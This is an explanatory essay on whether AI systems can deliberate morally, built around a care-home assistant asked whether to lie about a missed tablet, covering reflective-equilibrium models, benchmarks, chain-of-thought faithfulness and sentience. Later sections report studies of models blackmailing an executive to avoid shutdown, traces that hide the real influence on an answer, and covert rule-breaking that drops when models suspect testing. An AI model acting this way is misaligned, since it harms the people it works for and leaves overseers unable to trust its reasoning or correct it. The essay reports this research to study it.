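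- Systematicity measures how much the theory implies with how few principles. It is S = 1 − ((p − 1)/c)², where p is the number of principles and c is the number of sentences, including negations, that follow from them. A theory with one principle scores 1.
- Faithfulness measures how much of the agent's starting point survives. It is F = 1 − (r/N)², where r is the number of initial commitments that the agent has dropped or reversed.

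The overall score is a weighted average. In their main examples, Beisbart and colleagues use

Z = 0.35A + 0.55S + 0.1F

The procedure alternates between two steps. It first holds the commitments fixed and chooses the theory that gives the highest Z. Then it holds the theory fixed and chooses the commitments that give the highest Z. It breaks ties at random and stops when neither step changes anything.

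### The assistant in equilibrium

Beisbart and colleagues try the model on seven abstract sentences. The sentences below have the same logical relations, so the results carry over to the care home. The two general principles are H, that the assistant must never say anything false, and R, that it must say or withhold whatever a resident asks it to. The other five sentences are about particular situations.

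| Sentence | According to H | According to R |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It must not lie to a nurse about a dose on its own initiative. | True | No view |
| 2. It must not tell the daughter that her mother took the tablet. | True | False |
| 3. If a resident asks it to answer a nurse truthfully, it must not lie instead. | True | True |
| 4. If a resident asks, it must tell her grandson that she loved his present, even if she didn't. | False | True |
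| 5. If a resident asks, it must keep quiet about her visitors. | No view | True |

Suppose the assistant starts out accepting R and sentences 1, 2 and 3. The mother has asked it to say that she took the tablet, so R implies that sentence 2 is false, and the assistant's commitments conflict.

The assistant first looks for a theory. H contradicts one of the assistant's commitments, R, which adds 1 to d. H also settles two sentences on which the assistant has no view, H itself and sentence 4, which adds 0.6. So d is 1.6, A is 1 − (1.6/7)² ≈ 0.948, and Z is about 0.982. R contradicts sentence 2, doesn't imply sentence 1, and settles three sentences on which the assistant has no view, so d is 2.9 and Z is about 0.940. No other theory scores higher than H, so the assistant adopts H.

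In the second step, the procedure revises its commitments to fit H. If it gives up R, the fit is perfect but faithfulness falls slightly, and Z is about 0.998. If it keeps R, faithfulness is perfect but the fit isn't, and Z is about 0.993, so it gives up R. It also accepts H and rejects sentence 4, since H implies both. Another round changes nothing, so the procedure stops.

So the assistant has given up a general principle because of its judgement about one lie, something a machine that only classified cases could not have done.

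The result depends on the weights. If the weights of account and faithfulness are swapped, the assistant keeps R as well as H, and the procedure ends with contradictory commitments. Beisbart and colleagues don't claim to know the right weights. They point out that critics who call reflective equilibrium too conservative are assuming something about how much faithfulness counts.

The second example reflects less well on the model. Suppose the assistant begins with sentences 1 to 5 and neither general principle. Many people would accept all five sentences, which don't contradict one another. But H contradicts sentence 4 and R contradicts sentence 2, so the model has two equally good end states, one with each principle, and reaches one or the other by chance.

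If R is chosen at random, the first theory consists of R and sentence 1, and the assistant reverses its verdict on sentence 2 to fit. Sentence 1 then drops out of the theory, because a single principle increases systematicity more than it reduces account, and the assistant drops it from its commitments too. The assistant ends up obliged to lie to the daughter, with no view about whether it may lie to a nurse on its own initiative. If H is chosen instead, the assistant ends up refusing to tell the grandson a kind lie about his present.

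A sensible person would keep all five judgements and look for a better principle. One candidate is that the assistant should say, or keep quiet about, whatever a resident asks it to, but must never say anything false that puts someone at risk. Given that a false answer about a dose puts someone at risk, all five judgements follow from this principle. When it is added to the pool, the model adopts it, keeps every initial commitment and reaches the maximum score of 1.

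But someone has to think of that sentence, because the model can't add to its pool. The perfect score is also too easy to get, since the new principle counts as one sentence even though it contains an exception. Anybody could do equally well by packing enough exceptions into a single sentence. Beisbart and colleagues suggest leaving complicated principles out of the pool, but then whoever assembles the pool would decide in advance which exceptions are reasonable.

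### What the model leaves out

Beisbart and colleagues prove that the procedure always stops and that no step lowers the score. It may not find the best combination, because each step changes either the theory or the commitments, never both. They ran it on their seven sentences from 500 random starting points, and it reached a best combination 95% of the time. With 500 random sets of weights, the figure was 88%. These results show that the procedure is good at maximising Z, but maximising Z is different from finding out what is right.

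The model covers some of what the care worker did and omits the rest.

| Part of deliberation | In the model |
|---|---|
| Finding missing facts | Absent. The sentences and their logical relations never change. |
| Inventing options | Absent. An option has to be in the pool already. |
| Weighing conflicting reasons | Partly present. The model trades commitments off against one another, but each counts the same. |
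| Revising principles and verdicts | Present, as long as the replacement is in the pool. |
| Standing behind a decision | Absent. The procedure ends when no change would improve the score. |

Because the model weights all commitments equally, the assistant could give up its ban on lying to a nurse as readily as its view about a gift. Beisbart and colleagues say weights for individual commitments would be easy to add, but they left them out to keep the model simple. Someone would still have to choose the weights, as Anderson and Anderson's doctors and ethicists chose scores.

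Sparks would also object that the assistant can revise any sentence in the pool but not Z. It never checks whether it gives simplicity too much weight, even when simplicity leads it to drop a sound judgement. The builders could add sentences about how to weigh simplicity, but a fixed procedure would still have to revise those sentences. It isn't obvious that people escape this problem. The care worker can decide that she has been too fond of simple rules, but she makes that decision with the habits of thought she has at the time.

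The model also gives little reason to expect agreement. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) modelled a community in which every member is sure to reach an equilibrium, but found it surprisingly difficult to get the community to converge on a small number of equilibria. Two care homes could therefore install identical assistants, give them slightly different initial judgements, and get opposite answers for the daughter, each supported by a consistent set of principles.

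### The cost of looking further

Other kinds of program can do some of what this model can't. A program can decide whether to ask the mother a question by weighing the drawbacks of asking against the chance that her answer would change its decision. It can also invent options by combining simple actions into plans. The care worker suggested such a plan, which was to talk to the mother, sit with her and let her speak to her daughter.

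Finding the best plan is difficult because actions can be combined in so many ways. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* calculates how the work grows for a machine searching for the plan with the best consequences, on the generous assumption that an oracle instantly gives the moral value of any plan's outcome. With n possible actions, the machine must consult the oracle n times to find the best single action, and 2ⁿ − 1 times to find the best plan if each action can occur at most once. If the order of the actions matters, the number grows even faster, roughly in proportion to n! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n).

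| Possible actions | Single actions | Plans, ignoring order | Plans, if order matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 20 | 1,048,575 | about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ |

The order of actions often matters. Ringing the nurse before talking to the mother, for example, might destroy the trust that would have led the mother to speak to her daughter. A machine that considered a billion plans a second would need about 200 years to consider every ordered plan made from 20 actions.

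Applying rules takes much less computation than deliberating. A machine that has stored the right response to every situation can look it up in a single step, however long the list is. But this works only if the machine recognises the situation correctly and the stored response is appropriate every time that situation occurs. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* calls these conditions immensely hard to satisfy. It also reports a comparison by Lindner and colleagues of ways to check whether a plan is permissible. The time needed to check a plan against rules about acts grows only in proportion to the size of the problem. The utilitarian check is PSPACE-complete, and no known method for solving PSPACE-complete problems stays fast as the problems get larger.

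So the assistant's builders face a trade-off. A rule against lying lets the assistant answer the daughter quickly, but the people who wrote the rule had to deliberate in advance and may not have thought of this case. A search of the consequences could find the option they missed, but it may not finish while she is still on the line.

Revising principles is also computationally demanding. An agent can accept a sentence, reject it or have no view, so seven sentences allow 3⁷ = 2,187 sets of commitments, and 50 sentences allow about 7 × 10²³. Beisbart and colleagues concede that their procedure needs a lot of computation, and suggest changing at most one commitment at a time. Guarini reaches a similar conclusion about reasoning from cases. He thinks similarity can help make a group of related judgements coherent, but not an agent's whole moral outlook.

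*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. If perfection means always finding the best plan, perfect moral people are impossible for the same reason. There is some evidence that people notice the effort of looking for the best plan. In an experiment that Joshua Greene and colleagues published in 2008, an extra mental task slowed people's utilitarian judgements but not their other moral judgements.

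The care worker thought of perhaps four plans, not a million, and one of them was good. A machine deliberating in a care home would also need to tell which few plans are worth considering. Neither the oracle nor the model of reflective equilibrium gives it that ability.

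## Whether models that reason before answering deliberate

Many current language models, called reasoning models, write a passage of intermediate text before they answer. In this text, known as a chain of thought or thinking trace, the model may list considerations, try an answer, find a fault in it and start again. Developers train models to do this mainly by reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when a trace ends in a good answer.

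If such a model ran the care home's assistant, its trace might resemble what the care worker thought during the daughter's call. It might include the point that nobody knows why the mother left her tablet, and a suggestion to ask her. The complaint that machines only sort cases does not obviously apply to these newer models, because they write out reasoning before giving a verdict and Delphi did not. Whether their traces amount to deliberation depends on how the models learn to write them and on whether the traces affect the models' answers and actions.

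### Training on the text of a rule

In *Deliberative Alignment*, which OpenAI published in December 2024, Guan and colleagues describe a way to teach a model written rules and make it reason about them. It has five steps:

1. The developers write a specification of how the model should handle various kinds of request.
2. They show a model a request together with the relevant part of the specification. The model writes a trace that refers to the specification, and then an answer.
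3. Another model, which also has the specification, grades the results, and the developers keep the good ones.
4. The developers delete the specification from the prompts and train the model on the requests, traces and answers that remain. The model learns to recall the rules without seeing them.
5. In a further round of reinforcement learning, a judge model that has the specification scores the answers. It doesn't see the traces, because rewarding attractive traces might teach the model to hide its real reasons.

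OpenAI's method differs from training on verdicts alone, even when the people who give the verdicts follow written guidelines. A model trained on verdicts has to infer the guidelines from them, like the new care worker who had to work out from other people's reprimands whether she could mislead relatives. A model trained by OpenAI's method could reason from the sentence "do not mislead relatives", if its developers had thought to write it.

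Guan and colleagues reported that the method made OpenAI's models better at refusing harmful requests, including disguised ones, and less likely to refuse harmless ones. But the specification contains the company's safety policies, which mostly determine whether the model should comply, refuse or give a limited answer. The model identifies the rule that covers the request and applies it, which is what Kant called determining judgement. Training also discourages the model from questioning the rules, because the judge would give it a low score if it concluded in its trace that a rule was mistaken and answered accordingly.

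### Rules and judgement in Claude's constitution

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives rules a smaller role. Its *Claude's Constitution* compares giving a model clear rules with cultivating good judgement and sound values. Rules are more predictable and transparent, make violations easier to spot, and protect the model against manipulation, but they fail in situations their writers didn't foresee. Anthropic generally prefers judgement, and wants Claude to understand situations well enough to construct the rules itself.

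One of its reasons is about how models learn. If developers train Claude to recommend professional help whenever people discuss their emotions, even when this doesn't help them, Claude may also learn that it is the kind of thing that puts protecting itself above people's needs. The care worker's new rule, never to discuss medicines with relatives, carries a similar risk. She adopted it so that a refusal wouldn't reveal or conceal anything about a particular resident. An assistant that learnt the rule without that reason might learn to protect the care home from complaints, and become evasive with the nurse as well.

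The constitution still contains some fixed limits, which Anthropic calls "hard constraints" and reserves for especially high-stakes behaviour, such as helping with biological weapons. Anthropic also asks Claude to prioritise not undermining human oversight, even when Claude is confident that ethics requires otherwise, because imperfect training could leave Claude with bad values that it can't detect. These requirements limit what Claude's deliberation may change, but people deliberate within limits too. A nurse may refuse to give a drug without a prescription however persuasive the patient is, partly because she knows that persuasive patients are sometimes wrong.

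Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that Anthropic uses the constitution to create synthetic training data and to rank Claude's responses. According to The Decoder, the previous version was basically a list of principles, while the new one explains why they matter. Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, complains that the constitution gives little information about how it is used in training. Without that information, outsiders can't tell how much Claude learns from the explanations and how much from the rankings, which are verdicts on its answers.

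*Governing AI through character* raises an objection about who may revise the principles. Claude may disagree openly or refuse a harmful request, but Anthropic classes some other kinds of disagreement as misalignment. Anthropic also made many moral judgements beforehand when it chose the principles, prompts and labels. This description is fair, although every child also starts with principles that somebody else chose. The main difference between the care worker and Claude is that nobody can retrain her if she comes to reject hers.

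### What most tests measure

A developer's account of what it wants from a model is not evidence of what the model does. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested the ethical competence of language models, and found that the tests focused on classification.

| What the papers did | Papers |
|---|---|
| Asked models for verdicts | 68 (99%) |
| Compared the verdicts with a reference answer | 52 (75%) |
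| Asked for justifications | 33 (48%) |
| Assessed the quality of the reasoning | 27 (39%) |
| Tested whether models could tell that they needed more information | 3 (4%) |
| Tested whether the justifications were the real basis of the verdicts | 0 |

Almost all the papers used short cases in which the relevant facts stood out. Snoswell and colleagues compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model and testing it on the last 1%. Kilov and colleagues hid the relevant facts among irrelevant ones to test the rest of that work. Only two of the 69 papers let the model act in a changing situation, where it might have looked for facts or created options as the care worker did.

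The survey also objects to the reference answers. Reasonable people disagree about most complicated moral problems, so a model that departs from a majority verdict may not be wrong. The survey favours testing whether a model avoids unreasonable verdicts, gives adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike and makes understandable mistakes. This is close to how people judge one another. The care worker's manager might disagree with her about what to tell the daughter and still think she had handled the call well.

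### Grading the steps

In October 2025, Chiu, Lee and colleagues released *MoReBench*, a benchmark that grades reasoning and accepts more than one conclusion. It contains 1,000 scenarios, some about people who want advice and others about AI systems that have to act. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria for each scenario, and a second expert reviewed each set. The resulting 23,018 criteria cover five things: identifying the relevant considerations, reasoning clearly, integrating the considerations logically, helping with the decision and avoiding harmful advice.

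Each criterion has a weight from −3 to +3. A response satisfies a positive criterion by meeting it, and a negative one by not doing what it describes. As the authors describe the score, it runs from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × (total weight of the satisfied criteria) / (total weight of all the criteria)

where the weights count without their signs. A short set of criteria for the missed tablet might look like this:

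| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Notes that nobody knows why the mother left the tablet | +3 |
| Weighs the risk of a seizure against the mother's wishes | +3 |
| Suggests speaking to the mother first | +2 |
| Notes that refusing to answer may also mislead the daughter | +1 |
| Recommends telling the daughter a falsehood | −3 |

The weights add up to 12. A response that does everything in the first four rows and then recommends the lie scores 9/12, or 75. Another response weighs the risk against the mother's wishes, mentions none of the other points and recommends declining to answer. It scores 6/12, or 50. This is reasonable if the test is of reasoning, but it means a response can score high and still give bad advice.

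Chiu and colleagues applied their criteria to the thinking traces of 14 models on the 500 scenarios they plan to make public. For several commercial models, they had only summaries of the traces. A language model did the grading and agreed fairly well with human experts. On average, the traces satisfied 81.1% of the criteria about harm but only 47.9% of those about integrating considerations logically. These averages come from the paper's results table, but its text gives 77.5% and 41.5% without explaining the difference. The averages for the other three dimensions were between 50% and 54%.

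The high score for avoiding harm means less than it seems to, because a model can satisfy a negative criterion with an empty answer. The lower scores are also hard to interpret. To check their criteria, the researchers asked experts to write essays of about 500 words on 30 scenarios. Out of a maximum of 1, the best essays averaged 0.53 in one group and 0.55 in another group that defended the opposite conclusions. The similar averages suggest that the criteria don't favour either conclusion. But averages this far below 1 also show that experts who were trying to reason well missed many of the points other experts wanted. The formula as printed gives scores from −1 to 1, so the essays' averages can't safely be compared with the models' percentages.

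In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that the benchmark underrates the models. They asked models to write criteria, as the experts had. The lists from three leading models covered between 84% and 89% of what the experts had included, while the same models' ordinary answers scored between 68% and 72%. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the experts' criteria were too specific under the benchmark's instructions, which require a criterion to reflect what most good responses would include. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite these criteria and Gemini 3.1 Pro review the changes. The average score of 13 models, including those two, then rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

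The first result is good evidence that the models have learned more moral considerations than they mention. The second is weaker, because broader criteria are easier for any answer to meet. On the rewritten benchmark, Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored 89.0 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2. The scores are probably this close because the test now measures little more than whether an answer mentions the obvious points, though small models may reason about ethics nearly as well as the best ones. Zhu and Lazar say that their results don't settle whether models reach their judgements for the right sort of reasons.

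Mentioning considerations is also only part of deliberation. A model could choose its verdict immediately, write down every consideration on the experts' list and get full marks.

### Five models and twenty steps

Another approach prescribes the order in which a system deliberates. In *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor*, Kim and Ahn (2026) built a system that takes a dilemma through up to 20 steps inspired by Rawls's reflective equilibrium. It first forms an intuitive judgement and compares it with moral principles from a library. If they agree, it skips most of the remaining steps. If they conflict, it looks for alternatives and assigns points to the considerations for and against each candidate judgement. It adopts a candidate whose support exceeds its opposition by at least 30 points, and otherwise makes further adjustments.

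The formal model of reflective equilibrium has to choose from a fixed pool of sentences. Kim and Ahn's system can write new ones, so it could come up with a principle about false statements that put someone at risk. But while Beisbart and colleagues' procedure is guaranteed to improve at each step by its own measure, Kim and Ahn's system has no such guarantee, and its points come from language models.

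Kim and Ahn compared four versions of the system on 20 dilemmas. The simplest used one model for the whole procedure. The most elaborate divided the work among specialised agents, consulted five models from different companies at certain steps, and could look up principles and earlier cases. Each version ran 500 times. The same five models then graded the advice.

On a five-point scale, the elaborate version scored 0.21 higher than the simplest for how well it justified its advice and 0.12 higher for consistency. It also scored 0.13 higher on an index of how well the advice fitted ethical principles, but it scored 0.47 lower for carrying out the steps properly. Part of that drop may come from the grading, since the graders saw all 20 steps together for the simplest version and one at a time for the others. The overall averages of the two versions did not differ significantly. Dividing the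 work among agents without adding other models produced no significant gain on any measure.

Consulting several models seems to improve the reasons a little, based on grades from those same models. No human ethicist graded the advice in this comparison. In an earlier trial of the 20 steps, human experts gave an average mark of 3.85 out of 5, while the models gave 4.25.

Kim and Ahn's experiment can't show whether deliberating helps, because all four versions follow the same procedure and none answers immediately. There is some evidence that written reasoning doesn't automatically improve moral answers. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* reports a 2023 study by Ma and colleagues in which asking a model to think step by step lowered its accuracy on a set of moral questions by 4%, while asking it to consider what would happen if the facts were different raised it by 9 to 16%. Those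 models are now old, but the contrast suggests that the kind of reasoning matters more than the amount.

*Limitations of Computational Morality* argues that computing ethics by reflective equilibrium is misguided unless it includes an analysis of the moral concepts involved. This is a serious objection to a machine presented as a moral authority, but Kim and Ahn describe their system as an executor of a procedure, not a moral agent, and leave the decision to the person it advises.

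### Performance and competence

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, February 2026), by Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities, distinguishes moral performance from moral competence. A model performs well if it gives morally appropriate answers, and it is competent if it gives them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author, told the UAB Reporter (2026) that a model can perform well without understanding, and that people who speak of a model's moral expertise are assuming an ability nobody has tested for.

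The distinction matters in practice because a model may encounter cases unlike those it was tested on. Suppose the assistant declines to lie about the tablet because its training data contained many stories in which lying to relatives ended badly. It might also refuse to keep quiet about a surprise party for the daughter.

Haas and colleagues propose three kinds of test. One uses strange new cases whose answers a model can't have memorised, and which punish it for guessing what the questioner wants to hear. Another repeats the same case with different wording and in different formats. This is necessary because models have sometimes given opposite answers to identical questions, depending on whether they had to choose from a list or write a short reply. The remaining kind changes one fact at a time, to find out whether the model responds to morally relevant changes and ignores the others.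 For the missed tablet, the tests might include these changes:

| Change to the case | What a competent model would do |
|---|---|
| The daughter rings on a Tuesday instead of a Monday. | Keep its verdict |
| The question comes as a multiple-choice item. | Keep its verdict |
| The mother has given the daughter authority over her medical care. | Reconsider whether to tell her |
| The tablet is vitamin C. | Give less weight to the risk of harm |
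| The mother wants to hide a birthday present, not a missed dose. | Reconsider whether a lie would be wrong |

The authors acknowledge that morality varies between cultures, so people in different places may disagree about which changes are relevant. They suggest that writing tests for different cultures may require an international effort.

Passing would be much stronger evidence of a model's competence than only matching a majority's verdicts, but it wouldn't show that the model deliberates. Delphi responded to some relevant changes without writing any reasoning, and a good enough classifier might respond to every relevant change in the table. To find out whether a reasoning model deliberates, researchers also have to examine how its trace is connected to its verdict.

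### Whether the trace produces the verdict

The trace might be a rationalisation that the model writes to fit a verdict already settled by something else. Chiu and colleagues' comparison of traces with final answers can't rule this out. After correcting for length, they found a moderate correlation (0.47) between the quality of models' traces and the quality of their final answers, but it was not statistically significant. Without the correction, it was only 0.21. Even a strong correlation would show only that the same models tend to do well at both.

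A more direct method is to plant an influence on the answer and see whether the trace mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. Among cases where the hint led the model to change its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In the rest, a reader of the trace would have thought the model had reached its answer by reasoning about the question.

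These were factual questions, but the same thing could easily happen in the care home. If training has taught the assistant to please residents, it might side with the mother to please her but write a trace about her autonomy. Even if the trace contained a good argument, we couldn't use it to predict what the assistant would do when pleasing a resident conflicted with respecting her autonomy.

In August 2025, the research organisation METR found that when a hint was so complicated that a model had to work through it in writing to use it, the trace almost always showed that the model had done so. Traces are therefore more trustworthy when the model can't reach the answer without them. Models can often give moral verdicts without any steps, so traces are less trustworthy for these verdicts. Chiu and colleagues similarly suggest that smaller models sometimes scored higher than larger ones from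 the same company because the larger models may do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

MINT Lab describes a 2025 study in which Samway and colleagues gave more than 50 models 640 variations on the runaway train. The models appealed more often to duties when they reasoned before the verdict, and more often to consequences when they explained it afterwards. An explanation given afterwards is therefore a poor record of the earlier reasoning, though this doesn't show that the earlier reasoning had no effect on the verdict. Zhu and Lazar cite 2026 work by Shaw and colleagues, who found that irrelevant emotional details could shift models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in cases with little ambiguity. A trace that presented such a judgement as the result of weighing duties would omit part of its cause.

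People rationalise too. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in 2001 that most moral judgements come from quick intuitions and that people find reasons for them later. So occasional rationalisation doesn't show that a model never deliberates, any more than it shows that people never do. A builder needs to know whether the reasoning can change the verdict, and how often it does.

Researchers can test whether a verdict depends on the trace by cutting the trace short, inserting a mistake or deleting a consideration, and then letting the model finish. If the assistant's trace says that the mother is confused, and changing this to say that she is thinking clearly never alters the verdict, then the verdict doesn't depend on that sentence. Anthropic researchers ran tests of this kind on non-moral questions in 2023 and found that models depended on their reasoning much more in some tasks than in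 others. None of the 69 papers in Snoswell and colleagues' survey had applied such tests to moral verdicts.

The care worker's deliberation is less likely to be rationalisation because she put the daughter on hold and asked the mother a question without knowing the answer. If an assistant did the same, and then called the nurse because it had learnt about the double vision, it couldn't have chosen that response for that reason before it asked. Tests that let a model look for information would therefore provide better evidence of deliberation than even a detailed trace about a fixed story. Only three of the papers in the survey came close to such a test.

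### Whether models act on their verdicts

Deliberation is working out what to do, so it would be odd if its verdict had no influence on action. Snoswell and colleagues say that models' understanding of moral concepts far exceeds their moral behaviour, and doesn't predict it. They don't find this surprising, because a language model isn't an integrated individual. A model's answer to an ethical question and its behaviour during a task are separate outputs, and developers may have trained them with different rewards. The assistant could say in a test that it is wrong to deceive relatives, and then deceive the daughter because its instructions are to keep residents happy.

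In June 2025, Anthropic researchers Aengus Lynch and colleagues reported in *Agentic Misalignment* that they had given 16 models control of a fictional company's email account. A model would learn that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and that he was having an affair. In the main version, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs and GPT-4.1 in 80%. Some models wrote in their traces that blackmail was unethical and then went ahead. The researchers had designed the situation to leave few alternatives, and they knew of no real case. Developers have since replaced these models, but the experiment shows that a model can correctly judge an action to be wrong in its trace and still take it.

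The gap between a model's verdict and its action resembles what philosophers call weakness of will. A person who tells a lie while believing it to be wrong has still judged it wrong, at least according to externalists. The gap therefore doesn't prove that models make no moral judgements, but it does show that some of their traces fail to settle what the model does, which is one function of deliberation.

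Training can narrow the gap. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, applied deliberative alignment. They taught models written principles against covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information from users, and trained them to reason about these principles before acting. Across a range of tests, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the trained models also wrote more often that they might be in a test. The researchers found that this awareness reduced covert actions, and couldn't rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

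Another way to connect verdicts to actions is to have one system check another. MINT Lab mentions a 2021 experiment in which Hendrycks and colleagues used a language model's moral judgements to steer a program through text adventure games. This cut the program's immoral actions by 39% without harming its performance. One system supplied the verdict and another acted on it, so neither did everything the care worker did.

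Anthropic acknowledges in its constitution that Claude may not always behave as the document describes, and promises to report the differences. The obvious precaution for a care home is to test how an assistant behaves in realistic calls, including calls it has no reason to think are tests, and to give little weight to its answers in an ethics exam.

### A model that passes every test

Suppose a future assistant does well on all of this. It responds to relevant changes in a case and ignores irrelevant ones. Changing an important line in its trace changes its verdict. It asks the mother why she left the tablet, proposes that she speak to her daughter, and does what it concluded it should do, whether or not it suspects it is being tested.

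It would be hard to argue that this assistant only classifies, because it would find missing facts, invent options and weigh reasons. These activities would explain its behaviour as well as they explain the care worker's. Someone could still object that real deliberation must feel like something or happen in a conscious mind, but that is a different objection from saying that the assistant only sorts cases.

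The tests would be less useful for finding out whether the assistant can revise its principles. A reasoning model can write that a rule is mistaken and propose a better one. But if its developers trained it with a judge that rewarded compliance with a specification, its agreement with the specification is weak evidence that it has examined the rules and found them good. Researchers could test this by giving a model a rule with a hidden flaw and cases that expose it, then checking whether the model identifies the flaw. They would also need cases where the rule is sound and a user offers a clever argument against it, because a model that gives up its principles too easily isn't deliberating well either.

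Revisions also have to last. The care worker will still be following her new policy on medicines next week, but an assistant might work out the same policy in its trace and lose it when the conversation ends. Kim and Ahn's system stores its past cases and can consult them, but its underlying models and principles stay the same. If the assistant's builders save its new policy and use it to train the next version, the assistant has proposed a change to its principles and the builders have decided to accept it.

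## Whether moral judgement requires sentience

The imagined assistant that passed every test could still feel nothing. It might learn that the mother is afraid of being moved to another home, and treat her fear as a reason not to tell the daughter, without ever having been afraid itself. Some critics think this lack of feeling is enough to show that it makes no moral judgements.

The complaint that machines can't judge because they can't feel combines at least four claims.

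| A being must be able to feel in order to | If this is true of the assistant |
|---|---|
| learn what moral words mean | It uses the word "wrong" without meaning what people mean by it. |
| classify cases correctly | It gives wrong answers, for instance because it misses how frightened the mother is. |
| be moved by a verdict | It labels the lie wrong, but the label gives it no inclination to tell the truth. |
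| be responsible for a verdict | Nobody can fairly blame it if it lies and the mother has a seizure. |

A person can accept some of these claims and reject others. A nine-year-old who says it was wrong to trick her brother has made a moral judgement, though adults wouldn't hold her fully responsible for acting on it. Unless internalists are right that moral judgement brings motivation with it, the assistant doesn't need to be motivated by its verdict to have made a moral judgement. The claims about learning and classifying more directly threaten the argument for machine judgement, because that argument requires a machine to learn moral rules and apply them correctly.

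### Moral zombies

Philosophers of mind use the word "zombie" for an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person and behaves like one, but has no experiences. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) asks whether such a being could be a moral agent. A moral zombie would give to charity without pleasure and sometimes betray its friends without guilt. Véliz thinks algorithms are already a little like moral zombies, because they do some things people do, such as choosing job candidates, without feeling anything.

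Her argument is roughly this:

1. A moral agent acts for moral reasons and is answerable to others for what it does.
2. To act for a moral reason, a being must care about it.
3. A being that can't feel can't care about anything.
4. Algorithms can't feel.
5. So algorithms are not moral agents.

One of Véliz's examples is a robot that carries a stranger's shopping. The stranger's arms ache, but Véliz says that for the robot this is only an instruction, not a reason, because the robot has no desires and does not know what aching arms feel like. At most, a machine without feelings has a list of "values" with numerical weights. MedEthEx, with its scores from −2 to +2, fits this description well. Véliz also denies that Moor's explicit ethical agents are a separate type from his full ones, because she thinks that identifying ethical problems and responding to them adequately requires sentience.

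Véliz's conclusion is about agency, but the argument is relevant to all four claims, though it gives the least support to the one about classifying. By definition, a moral zombie behaves exactly as a person would, so it would label the assistant's lie as a person would. If moral zombies are possible, correct classification doesn't require feeling. If they are impossible because anything that works like a human mind must also feel, then a machine that worked like one would feel too. Neither possibility helps predict how well a real machine will classify, because no real machine copies everything a human mind does.

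Véliz has a separate reason to doubt that real algorithms will classify correctly. A program follows instructions, and instructions are only proxies for moral reasons. A robot that avoids making people cry will usually avoid hurting them, but it will also refuse to vaccinate a child. Its programmers can add an exception for vaccinations, but McDowell would say that they will always need to add more. A sentient robot that followed the same instructions would have the same problem.

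Some of the other evidence is out of date. Véliz wrote that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, and that people can only program it one way or another. Users now argue with language models every day, and the models often change their answers, sometimes too readily. Véliz could reply that a model can process an argument without caring about its conclusion. But then her case depends on premise 3, and the claim that machines are inflexible no longer supports it.

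### Whether "wrong" gets its meaning from feeling

Sentimentalists have the most direct argument that a being without feelings can't learn moral words. In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume asks the reader to examine a wilful murder. However closely readers inspect the motives and events, he says, they won't find the vice until they look inside themselves and notice a feeling of disapproval.

The philosopher Jesse Prinz developed this idea in *The Emotional Construction of Morals* (2007). In his account, moral concepts are built from emotions, and someone who thinks an act is wrong has a sentiment about it, meaning a lasting disposition to feel certain emotions. If the care worker thinks it is wrong to lie to relatives, she is disposed to feel guilty when she does it and angry when a colleague does. She doesn't have to feel anything when she states her view. An assistant without emotions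 would have no such dispositions, so it could predict which acts people call wrong but couldn't think any act was wrong.

Suppose the care worker becomes so depressed that she no longer feels anything, but she still says that neglecting residents is wrong. She seems to mean what she always meant. A sentimentalist can answer that she would feel guilty if she were well, or that she learnt the word "wrong" while she could still feel. Either answer explains how she can make moral judgements, but neither applies to a machine that has never felt anything. So such cases can't refute the claim that learning moral words requires feeling.

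Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, replies to a related argument by Raffaele Rodogno, who compares "wrong" to "red". In his example, a blind woman has a device that tells her the frequency of light coming from anything she touches. She can sort objects by colour and make many of the inferences that sighted people make. Rodogno thinks she still can't grasp why some colours seem calm or cheerful, because this depends on how they look. Similarly, he thinks that only someone with moral emotions can fully understand "wrong".

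Semler gives three replies. First, it is too demanding to say that the blind woman lacks the concept of red because she can't make some of the inferences. Second, she can learn that blue calms people, and the science that explains why. Third, nobody has established that a being without emotions would use "wrong" incorrectly, so whether it would is an empirical question.

In the colour comparison, sighted people set the standard for the word "red", and the blind woman has to defer to them. If people's emotions set the standard for "wrong" in the same way, a machine without emotions can only defer to people, and its verdicts are reports of what they disapprove of. If moral principles are synthetic and a priori, as Kant and Boghossian think, "wrong" is more like "prime number" than "red", and nobody needs to have seen or felt anything in particular to understand it. Semler can accept that emotions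 help people acquire moral concepts, but must deny the disputed premise that emotions are part of those concepts.

### Kant and the feeling of respect

Although Kant based morality on reason, the philosopher Dieter Schönecker draws on him in a chapter of *Kant and Artificial Intelligence* (Kim and Schönecker, 2022) to argue that practical reason, the kind that tells an agent what to do, cannot be artificial. *Can practical reason be artificial?* sets out an argument of this kind. It holds that a typical human moral subject must have moral feelings to recognise that the moral law is valid as a categorical imperative, which binds people regardless of what they want. Computers have no feelings, so they can't recognise this.

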